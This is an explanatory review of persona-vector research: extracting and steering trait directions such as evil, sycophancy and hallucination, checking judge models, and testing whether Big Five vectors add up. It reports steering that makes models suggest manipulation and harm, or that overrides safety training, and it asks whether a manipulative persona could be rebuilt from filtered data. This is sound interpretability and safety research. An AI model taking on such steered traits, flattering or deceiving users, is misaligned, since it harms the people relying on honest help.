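# Persona vectors and the recombination of character traits in language models

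## Trait vectors, steering, and what counts as an unseen persona

A trait vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to one character trait, such as sycophancy, cruelty or a habit of making things up. Researchers find the direction by comparing the model's internal activity when its replies show the trait with its activity when they do not. They can then add the vector to the model's activity as it generates text to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the standard method in 2025, call the direction a persona vector.

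The term "persona vector" can be confusing, because a persona is a whole character made up of several traits, but much of the literature uses the word for a single trait. A confidence trickster, for example, is charming, patient and indifferent to his victims, and none of these traits alone would make him a trickster. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) openly uses "persona" for a single trait, and notes that recent work uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". The distinction matters when asking whether a model that learned some traits separately can combine them into a character it never learned as a whole.

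### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a few dozen stacked layers of computation. The numbers these layers compute for a given input are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's parameters (or weights), which are set during training and then fixed.

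For each token, the model carries a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, through its layers. The list starts as a plain encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after any layer as the starting encoding plus the sum of all the additions so far, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation to keep the notation simple. Part of each addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each token separately.

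Researchers can easily intervene by adding a vector to the running sum. If they add one at layer 20, layer 21 receives it along with everything the earlier layers put in the stream. But attention and the perceptron are nonlinear, so doubling their input need not double their output, and adding a vector does not guarantee any particular behaviour.

### Difference in means

The standard way to find a trait vector is to subtract one average from another. The model answers a set of questions under instructions that call for the trait, and again under instructions that call for its opposite. For each response, researchers record the residual stream at one chosen layer and average it over the tokens of the response, so that each response becomes a single point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula, which in words is:

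trait vector = (average over responses that show the trait) − (average over responses that do not)

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands. Two sycophantic responses give the points (4, 1, 7) and (6, 3, 7), whose average is (5, 2, 7). Two candid responses to the same questions give (1, 1, 7) and (3, 1, 7), whose average is (2, 1, 7). The difference in means is (3, 1, 0). The third number, which might track the topic of the questions, is the largest in every response, but the subtraction removes it because it is the same in both groups.

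The vector captures whatever differs on average between the groups of responses, which is also the method's weakness. If the sycophantic responses also happened to be more cheerful, the vector would contain some cheerfulness.

### Steering

Steering applies the vector while the model generates text, at every token:

new activation = old activation + coefficient × vector

With the toy vector (3, 1, 0) and an old activation of (2, 2, 5), the steering coefficient does the following.

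| Coefficient | New activation | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (8, 4, 5) | strong push towards sycophancy |
| 1 | (5, 3, 5) | weaker push towards sycophancy |
| 0 | (2, 2, 5) | none: the unsteered baseline |
| −1 | (−1, 1, 5) | push away from sycophancy |

The effect also comes in degrees in a real model. Lambert describes a model steered with an "evil" vector. At a coefficient of 0.5, its advice is slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and harm, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content. He says the ceiling is not well established, and that some research suggests the effect eventually shrinks as the coefficient grows.

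Negative coefficients suppress a trait, and some studies also use them to produce its opposite. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of safety testing for models with personas, computes a direction for high conscientiousness from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences and flips its sign for personas that call for low conscientiousness.

Different studies use different scales for their coefficients. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) multiplies the raw vector by values from 0 to 2.5. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first rescale the vector, so that a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation at that layer. A coefficient of 2 is within the ordinary range for Zeng and colleagues, but with the rescaled vector it would add twice the length of a typical activation.

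### Scoring a trait and comparing directions

Because the experiments produce responses in bulk, another language model usually judges how sycophantic or evil each one is. This judge model receives a response and a description of the trait, and returns a trait score, usually from 0 to 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also have the judge rate coherence, which is sensible because steering a model too strongly can turn its text into gibberish.

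The results depend heavily on the judge model. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that Chen and colleagues had checked against human ratings. To keep either judge from grading its own writing, they had both score steered responses from a third model. The score curves had similar shapes for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. But their full inventory has 53 traits, and agreement on evil is weak evidence of agreement on a trait such as epistemic humility.

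The scores also let Zeng and colleagues sort traits by how a model responds to steering:

- A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points at the highest coefficient.
- It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- It is intractable if it starts below 70 and hardly moves, or if extraction fails, for instance because the model refuses to write the examples.

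"Natural" does not mean that the vector is inert, since a trait that starts at 95 has only five points left to gain.

Researchers compare trait vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the toy model has a humour vector of (−1, 3, 0), its cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector (3, 1, 0) is 0, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A flattery vector of (2, 2, 0) has a similarity of about 0.89 with the sycophancy vector. Adding the humour vector to the sycophancy vector therefore doesn't change the push along the sycophancy direction, but adding the flattery vector increases it by 80 per cent, even if the experimenter only wanted to add flattery.

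Many experiments take their traits from the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each dimension runs between two poles, such as solitary and outgoing for extraversion. Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.843 between an "outgoing" vector and a separately extracted "solitary" vector. Exact opposites would give −1. The outgoing vector with its sign flipped is therefore about 32 degrees from the solitary one, so flipping signs, as in *Persona Non Grata*, seems to only approximate the opposite trait's vector.

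Overlaps also occur between dimensions. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control by vector arithmetic, found a positive similarity between "nervous" and "careless". The paper suggests that the model learned this association from text in which anxious people are also inattentive.

### The linear representation hypothesis as two claims

Trait arithmetic relies on an older idea, the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if gender were a direction one could add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering. If a single direction encodes a feature, adding or subtracting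 that direction offers a way to control the feature.

The claim that "features are directions" is too vague to test. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the part worth keeping is two properties. We can derive predictions about traits from both.

- Composition as addition: when two features are present together, the network represents them as the sum of their vectors. Adding the vectors for humour and sycophancy should then raise both trait scores. If one trait swamps the other, or both collapse, that counts against the claim.
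- Intensity as scaling: a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature. The trait score should then rise with the coefficient and fall when the coefficient turns negative. A score that climbs and then drops counts against the claim, at least beyond the turning point.

Two vectors can each pass the scaling test but fail the addition test when combined, so a smooth curve for each trait is no evidence about how the two will combine.

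Neither claim is true or false of language models in general. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, but the weak one is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Results for word arithmetic also vary with the test. One set of word vectors reached 75 per cent accuracy on an early analogy test but fell below 30 per cent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and whether the model uses the information to produce its output or the information is merely present in the activations. Steering provides evidence about use, because researchers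 change the activations and observe the effect on the replies. Even a successful result doesn't settle what the vector is. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way, or the complete way, in which the model represents refusal.

Also, even when adding trait vectors works, it may leave out how the traits relate to each other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that an account built on feature vectors is incomplete without an explanation of how networks combine them to represent relationships. For example, someone who flatters people in order to deceive them has the same two traits as someone who flatters his boss and lies to his friends about something unrelated. A plain sum of a flattery vector and a deceit vector contains both traits but doesn't represent one as a means to the other.

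One way to look for the missing part is to extract a joint direction, a vector computed directly from examples that show two traits together. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this with personality functions from Carl Jung's typology. It measures how much of each joint direction the single-function vectors explain, rather than assuming that those vectors are adequate building blocks.

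### Filtered imitation data and three meanings of "unseen"

Language models learn to imitate people, some of them malicious, because most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote. A developer could try to prevent a model from imitating a harmful kind of character by removing the text that such people wrote. For example, a filter could remove text by manipulators who are charming, patient and cruel. It would still leave text by charming hosts, patient teachers and cruel drill sergeants, because a corpus without any charm, patience or cruelty would hardly represent human writing. This raises the question of whether a model trained on the remaining text could still combine these traits into a manipulator.

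The argument for yes is that networks may store parts and combine them as needed. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describes a network that represents simple images this way. It has separate features for colours and shapes, and it represents a green square by activating "green" and "square" together, without a feature for the pair. If traits work the same way, the filter has removed one combination of traits but left all the individual traits.

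One argument for answering no is that a character may not be a sum of its traits. A manipulator's character may depend on how his charm serves his cruelty, which the separate traits do not supply. The filter might also change the trait vectors themselves. If the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" does come from text in which the two occur together, then a model whose training data showed cruelty only in charmless people might learn a cruelty vector that points away from charm. Lee and colleagues report that, for factual knowledge, linear relations tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This finding makes the worry more plausible but does not confirm it, because it is a correlation and concerns facts rather than traits.

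Experiments that produce an "unseen" persona bear on this question to very different degrees, because the word covers three situations.

- The combination is unseen: nobody extracted the traits jointly. An experimenter extracts a vector for each trait and adds them. The model may have met thousands of characters with both traits during training.
- The parts come from separate sources: different datasets or different models supplied the traits. An experimenter might fine-tune (that is, train further) one copy of a model on sycophantic text and another on cruel text. The change in parameters that each round of fine-tuning produces is a weight-space trait vector, which the experimenter can scale and add to a further copy. No fine-tuning set contained both traits, but the original model's training data may have.
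- The persona is absent from the training data: the model never had an example of the whole character at any stage.

Only absence from the training data matches the filtering question, and success in the other two situations does not establish that absence, because the model may have encountered the persona during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a huge body of general text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour developed much more slowly than evil. Vectors from early versions still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors. A second model, Apertus-8B,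 gave qualitatively similar results.

So when an experimenter steers a finished model into a combined persona, the directions probably formed during pretraining, and the pretraining text may well have included the whole character. The study followed single traits, so it doesn't show when, or whether, a model learns particular combinations. A direct test would require training two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus with the persona removed, then trying equally hard to elicit the persona from both. The filter would have to remove descriptions of the persona as well as text in its voice, because a novelist's portrait of a manipulator may teach a model as much as the manipulator's own letters.

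## Extracting and steering evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a few mostly undesirable traits, chiefly evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Later researchers have applied it, with small changes, to dozens of other traits. Any weakness in how the method handles a single trait therefore carries over into experiments that combine trait vectors.

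### From a description to a vector

*PERSONA* runs the original pipeline on Big Five traits and sets out its stages. With hallucination as the example, they go like this:

1. The researcher writes a short description of the trait. For hallucination, Zeng and colleagues describe a model that invents plausible facts, sources or details and, at the low end, one that admits uncertainty.
2. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other discourages it. The questions give the trait a chance to appear: Zeng and colleagues ask, for instance, for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy.
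3. The model under study answers twenty of the questions under every system prompt, while the other twenty stay in reserve for testing. One reply per question and prompt makes 100 replies that should show the trait and 100 that should not.
4. The researcher takes the difference in means between the two groups, with activations averaged over the tokens of each reply. Doing this at every layer gives one candidate vector per layer.
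5. The researcher steers the model with the candidates on the reserved questions, has a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100 by the rubric, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

Researchers usually filter the replies between the third and fourth steps. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and grading of short answers, includes a reply in the average only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 for trait expression and at least 50 for coherence, a rule that follows Chen and colleagues. The filter matters most for a trait like evil, because a model with safety training will often refuse to act evil, and its refusals would otherwise end up in the "evil" average.

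Both groups come from a model following a system prompt, so the effect of following one should largely cancel in the subtraction, just as the topics of the questions do. Side effects of the trait instruction remain. For example, a model told to be evil may act like an exaggerated villain, and the vector would then capture theatrical behavior as well as malice.

The second step does not seem to need an especially strong model. In *PERSONA*, LLaMA-3-8B scored 9.60 out of 10 on a personality benchmark with vectors built from prompts written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8.93 when a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters wrote the prompts.

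The choice of layer makes a much bigger difference. The same researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards ten traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, always with a coefficient of 1. The average trait score was 71.4 at layer 20 and below 57 at the other four layers. Carelessness scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25, so anyone who tried only layers 15 and 25 would have concluded that carelessness hardly responds to steering. The best layer also differs between models. Zeng and colleagues most often found it at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway up each model without searching for the best one, which takes less compute but risks missing a narrow peak like the one for carelessness.

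A finished vector can also be used to monitor a model without steering it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies models playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, averages the activations over a reply and computes the dot product of that average with the trait vector, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With the toy sycophancy vector (3, 1, 0), an activation of (2, 2, 5) gives 8 and an activation of (5, 3, 5) gives 18, so the second reply counts as more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues also applied their vectors during fine-tuning. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, consider that approach more robust than steering alone, but also more work, because each trait needs its own validated training set.

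### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues ran the recipe on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they steered at five or more layers with coefficients from 0 to 2.5. Testing five layers and six coefficients, with about 200 replies per combination, produces about 6,000 replies per trait. For Qwen3-8B, the sweep took nearly ten hours per trait on one H100 graphics processor.

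They then sorted the traits using the earlier thresholds of 70 points for the unsteered score and 10 for the gain. The table lists, in order, the numbers of steerable, natural and intractable traits and the mean gain in points.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (talking to patients) | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.39 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.56 |
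| Generic (style and disposition) | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.36 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.30 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.09 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.66 |
| Agentic (carrying out tasks) | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.78 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.42 |

The generic row for gpt-oss-20b adds up to 18 because evil is missing. The model refused to write any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the researchers had nothing to subtract from. They later steered it with an evil vector from a related fine-tuned model. In Qwen3-8B, evil was one of the sixteen steerable generic traits. Since the failure in gpt-oss-20b occurred while collecting examples, it isn't evidence that the model lacks a direction for evil.

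Both models show all nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, without steering. They differ most on the generic traits, where gpt-oss-20b shows more traits by default and has more that resist steering. The models also differ in family and size, so this contrast may not come from stricter safety training, and Zeng and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

In Qwen3-8B, the largest gains were for being hyperbolic (42.28 points), impolite (40.78), rigid about protocol (39.32) and hallucinating (38.57). In gpt-oss-20b, hyperbole also ranked first (45.50) and sycophancy ranked fourth (32.74). In both models, the largest gains were mostly for exaggerated or undesirable styles. Competent, helpful behaviour barely changed, partly because the models already show it by default and have little room to gain.

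These gains are averages over all the layers tested, including layers where steering hardly works. In *PERSONA*, for example, carelessness rose from 2.8 unsteered to 84.4 at the best layer, a gain of about 82 points, but its average gain over the five layers was only 23. The average gain of 38.57 for hallucination could therefore reflect a much stronger effect at one layer.

Zeng and colleagues list humour as a "natural" trait of gpt-oss-20b, yet adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by 27.40 points on average. Empathy fell by 8.37 points. If a longer vector meant more of the trait, a trait near its ceiling should stay there when steered, so the fall in humour counts against the scaling claim, at least for that trait at a coefficient of 2.5. Humour still qualifies as natural because the thresholds set an upper limit on a natural trait's gain but no lower limit. The thresholds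 also don't cover every case. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b starts at 76.0 and gains 10.3, which strictly fits none of the three definitions, but the paper counts it as steerable.

The labels change little when the thresholds move. A baseline cut-off of 65 or 75 changes no labels, and a gain cut-off of 5 or 15 changes the labels of at most ten traits per model. The unsteered score alone predicts the label for 92.5 per cent of the traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this accuracy is expected, since the unsteered score is half of the label's definition. The result still suggests that the labels mostly reflect what a model does by default, and depend less on the quality of the vectors.

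#### The psychologist's judgement

Zeng and colleagues asked a board-certified psychologist, who had not seen the steering results, which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist picked seven. Six of these, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance, was steerable, and the psychologist had called it desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural, so the models' defaults matched the psychologist's view on 16 of the 17 traits.

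If six of the 17 traits were natural by chance, all six would be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 tries, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. But the trait names may explain much of it. Few people would call "over-pathologizing" or "boundary-violating" desirable, and a model trained to be helpful would be unlikely to show them by default. The division into desirable and undesirable traits is also one psychologist's view. The paper states that all ten undesirable traits are steerable, but its table lists one clinician trait as intractable in each model, which leaves nine.

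### What steering does to the rest of the reply

A high trait score is of little use if the reply no longer makes sense. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied the same recipe to Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score rose to a peak at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell from the start.

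Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for replies to a plain instruction to play the part. They averaged 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given such an instruction. These averages cover all trials, so if the trials include runs at coefficients near 20, where the text became incoherent, the averages overstate how much moderate steering lowers both scores. Even so, a model could earn a high sycophancy score by responding to every question with flattery and answering none of them.

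The comparison with prompting also depends on the kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (deception, sycophancy and similar) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirate, vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (Marie Curie, Alan Turing) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering improved most over prompting on hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy, scoring more than 60 points higher on hallucination. It did worst when one vector had to represent a whole character. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply knowledge such as Marie Curie's biography, whereas a prompt with her name lets the model recall it. This explanation fits the numbers, but the ranking is less certain than the table suggests. In their sweep over coefficients, archetypes reached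 higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table, though public figures did badly in both.

They also tested whether the distance between the two groups of examples predicts how well a vector steers. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, practically zero. An evil vector may therefore steer poorly even when the evil and harmless examples are cleanly separated.

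Some failures may come from the standard method, which uses the difference in means as the steering vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods on the traits of Chen and colleagues at a fixed coherence of 80, so that no method can raise its trait score by producing less coherent text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference in means reached a trait score of 49.8, while fixed vectors fitted in other ways reached between 87.7 and 89.0. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the difference in means reached 46.1 and the other fixed vectors reached between 64.8 and 79.3. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the difference in means did slightly better than the other fixed vectors, with 74.8 against at most 73.5. A trait that looks weak or intractable with the standard method may respond to a better vector, but the size of the improvement depends on the model.

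### Detecting a trait and controlling it

A direction that detects a trait well can still be poor at producing it. Frising and Balcells found this with the Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when playing Tony Soprano and strongly agreed when playing Logan Roy of *Succession*. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations gave a description in the character's own words.

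They then put the descriptions into the system prompt, asked the model ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. They used linear regression to find the direction along which the activations best predicted the trait score. Unlike subtracting one average from another, regression takes account of the degree of a trait, so a mildly extraverted character falls between strongly introverted and strongly extraverted ones.

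These directions worked well as detectors. When a prompt asked the model to answer in line with an adjective such as "talkative", the activation's position along the direction cleanly separated adjectives at the high end of each trait from those at the low end. The separation was best in the middle to late layers. The test was easy in one respect, because the prompt had just named the personality, so the position may have reflected the description of a trait more than the model's readiness to act on it.

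To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Directions fitted on the average over the prompt shifted the choice steadily from one pole to the other as the coefficient changed. Directions fitted on the average over the reply were less reliable. Those fitted on the last token of the prompt did not steer reliably, although they had separated the adjectives well. Half of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the directions, so even the successful result came from a fairly easy test.

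When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect at any coefficient. They also saw little effect in open-ended answers, though they judged these by reading them, without scoring them.

The two studies steered differently, so this may not contradict the large gains in the 53-trait audit. Frising and Balcells added their vector across all layers, but only at the last token of the prompt. The standard recipe adds it at every token of the reply, so their weak results in open-ended text are little evidence about that recipe. The result with the character description is harder to dismiss. Zeng and colleagues gave their models an ordinary question and no persona, so their gains show what steering does when nothing in the prompt opposes the vector. They did not test whether an evil vector would still override a system prompt that describes a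 kind and honest assistant.

### How far the judge models can be relied on

Almost every number so far comes from one language model grading another's text. The best check of this practice is in *PERSONA*. The researchers took 200 replies, 20 for each of ten Big Five traits, at coefficients from −1 to 2. Three human experts rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing the coefficients, and so did GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge model's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.91 across traits and never below 0.87. The average score was 3.28 for each model and 3.29 for the humans.

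That is good agreement, but it might be lower for replies that differ only slightly. The replies in this sample ranged from suppressed to strongly steered, and it is easy to agree that a wildly nervous reply is more nervous than a calm one. The sample also contained no evil, sycophantic or hallucinated replies. Hallucination is the hardest of these to judge, because an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, whereas nervousness is visible in the text. A judge that doesn't know the facts may reward a vague or confused tone instead.

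In their audit, Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge both models, so for half of the results it was grading its own replies. They acknowledge that their comparison with GPT-4.1-mini cannot rule out bias in those grades. They also kept scores for individual replies for only 22 of the 53 traits. In that subset, scores under one setting typically varied by about 15 points around their mean, and hallucination was among the most variable traits. An average gain of 38.57 may therefore combine some replies that contain many invented claims with others that hardly changed.

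The method is also circular in a way that changing the judge would not fix, because the system prompts, the questions and the rubric all come from the same short description of the trait. If the description of sycophancy leaves out something important, such as flattery that never states an opinion, neither the vector nor the score will capture it, and the experiment will still look like a success.

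### Random vectors and rival vectors

To measure how much of a trait vector's effect comes from its direction, researchers need to compare it with a random vector of the same length, because any strong disturbance might make a model ramble and invent things. If the trait vector raised the hallucination score by 40 points and a random vector raised it by 30, only 10 points would come from the trait vector's direction. This is less of a concern for sycophancy, since a confused model has no particular reason to agree with the user. Zeng and colleagues state that they ran neither this control nor one with shuffled labels, in which the researcher mixes up the two groups of examples before subtracting.

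A random vector as long as a trait vector can change a model's output a great deal, so the missing control in the audit matters. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and measured the change in the logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. They first added the trait vector, then a random perpendicular vector of the same length. In Qwen, the random vector moved the logits by a further 85 to 105 per cent of the distance the trait vector had moved them, and in Llama by 54 to 84 per cent. However, a shift in the logits need not be a shift in the trait, and they did not score replies steered by a random vector alone.

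The main claim of Venkatesh and Kurapath is about uniqueness. Many different vectors, they argue, have the same effect on behaviour, so successful steering cannot prove that a particular vector is the model's own representation of the trait. The argument starts from an approximation for small pushes:

new logits ≈ old logits + coefficient × J × vector

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each number of the residual stream. Some directions may have no effect on any logit. J times such a direction is zero, and these directions form the null space. Adding one of them to a trait vector changes the vector but not the output. If the later layers of the toy model don't use the third number, then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) steer in exactly the same way, although their cosine similarity is only 0.33, and testing the replies could not show which is the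 "real" sycophancy vector.

The algebra is sound, but it proves less about real models than Venkatesh and Kurapath claim. The proof treats the null space of J as fixed, but J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. They also measured the null space only indirectly, by counting the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations, about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama. They concede that they have not shown that the remaining directions have no effect on the output, and the logit results above suggest that many of them do.

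Their experiments on behaviour have a similar problem. They added random perpendicular vectors to a trait vector and compared the trait scores using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The mean d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, both below 0.2 and therefore negligible by convention, so the additions had little effect on the scores. But the added vectors had a length of 1, which may be very small compared with a long trait vector. In a later test with varied prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers. That is possible, but noise of that size would also make the earlier agreement between trait scores less informative.

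In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed about 123 degrees apart, yet the sentiment scores differed by a d of only 0.19. They take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. But the scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect. If the first made the text more cheerful, one would expect a vector pointing largely the other way to make it gloomier. They write that steering reliably shifted behaviour as intended, but they give no effect size against the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

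The modest version of the conclusion still stands. Barez and colleagues drew it for refusal, and Zeng and colleagues accept it for their own vectors. Whether a vector is unique hardly matters for controlling one trait, because any vector that works will do. Uniqueness matters more when researchers compare vectors to predict how traits will combine. The toy vectors for sycophancy, (3, 1, 0), and humour, (−1, 3, 0), are perpendicular. If extraction happened to add 9 to the ignored third number of both, the vectors would become (3, 1, 9) and (−1, 3, 9), and their cosine similarity would be 0.89. The two traits would then look nearly identical, even though steering with either vector would work exactly as before.

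## Adding Big Five vectors and blending roles: PERSONA and BILLY

A persona needs several traits at once, so single-trait vectors are only useful for building one if they still work when added together. The main evidence that they do comes from *PERSONA*, which steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Big Five vectors, first one at a time, then in pairs, and finally in mixtures that change with each turn of a conversation. In the best-documented pair, the scores were almost exactly as addition predicts. In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead blended vectors for whole professional roles, and one of the two roles almost vanished from the blend.

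### Ten vectors, one for each pole

*PERSONA* uses a separate vector for each pole of each dimension. The table gives the average trait score from GPT-4.1-mini at four steering coefficients.

| Dimension | Pole | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| | Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
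| | Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| | Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| | Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| | Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Eight of the ten scores rise at every step. The exceptions are dependable and calm, which have little room to rise because the model already scores 93.5 and 96.1 on them without steering. Subtracting those two vectors lowers the scores to 68.9 and 54.8, so the vectors do affect these traits. *The Steerable Self*, a separate study of Big Five steering in small Llama models, also found that adding vectors shifted traits consistently in both directions.

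The steps are very uneven, though. The score for carelessness rises 81 points between coefficients 0 and 1 but only 12 between 1 and 2, while the score for nervousness rises 33 and then 51. Using a coefficient of 2 is the same as adding a vector to itself, and even that doesn't exactly double the effect. So we have no general reason to expect the scores of two different traits to add up exactly, even if their vectors do.

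Steering barely raises self-interest, which scores only 20.8 at a coefficient of 2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same scores as GPT-4.1-mini, so the low figure isn't specific to one judge. A gain of 13 points would still make the trait steerable under the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues, although a character that scores 20.8 is far from self-interested.

*PERSONA* attributes the stall to safety training that resists antisocial traits. That could be right, but another result in the paper casts some doubt on it. On PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per Big Five dimension, the same method gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct a score of 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, the benchmark's name for low agreeableness, and so did a prompt with a single adjective. The paper presents this as proof that steering can overcome safety training. The two results come from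 different models, questions and judges, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a weak vector would explain the low score in Qwen just as well. Whatever the cause, the Qwen vector is poorly suited to building a selfish persona. If someone added it to vectors for charm and patience and didn't get a manipulative persona, the problem might be that one vector rather than the method of combining them.

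### Adding and subtracting with a questionnaire

To test the arithmetic, the researchers adapted the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire for the Big Five. People fill it in by rating descriptions of themselves, but language models' self-descriptions often differ from how they behave, so the researchers used GPT-4o to turn each item into a situation. For carelessness, the model being tested might be told that it has an important job interview the next morning and asked how it would prepare. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the answer from 1 to 5.

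Scores on most dimensions correlated with the steering coefficient at above 0.9, which *PERSONA* presents as strong linearity. But a correlation can be that high even when the relationship is clearly curved. The nervous scores in the table above, for example, rise by 6, 33 and 51 points in successive steps, yet correlate with the coefficient at 0.95.

The paper describes three operations on pairs:

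- Adding outgoing and compassionate raised both extraversion and agreeableness.
- Subtracting compassionate from outgoing kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.
- Subtracting solitary from outgoing raised extraversion further than outgoing alone. Because these two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, this is close to using a larger coefficient for outgoing, and it tests scaling more than combination.

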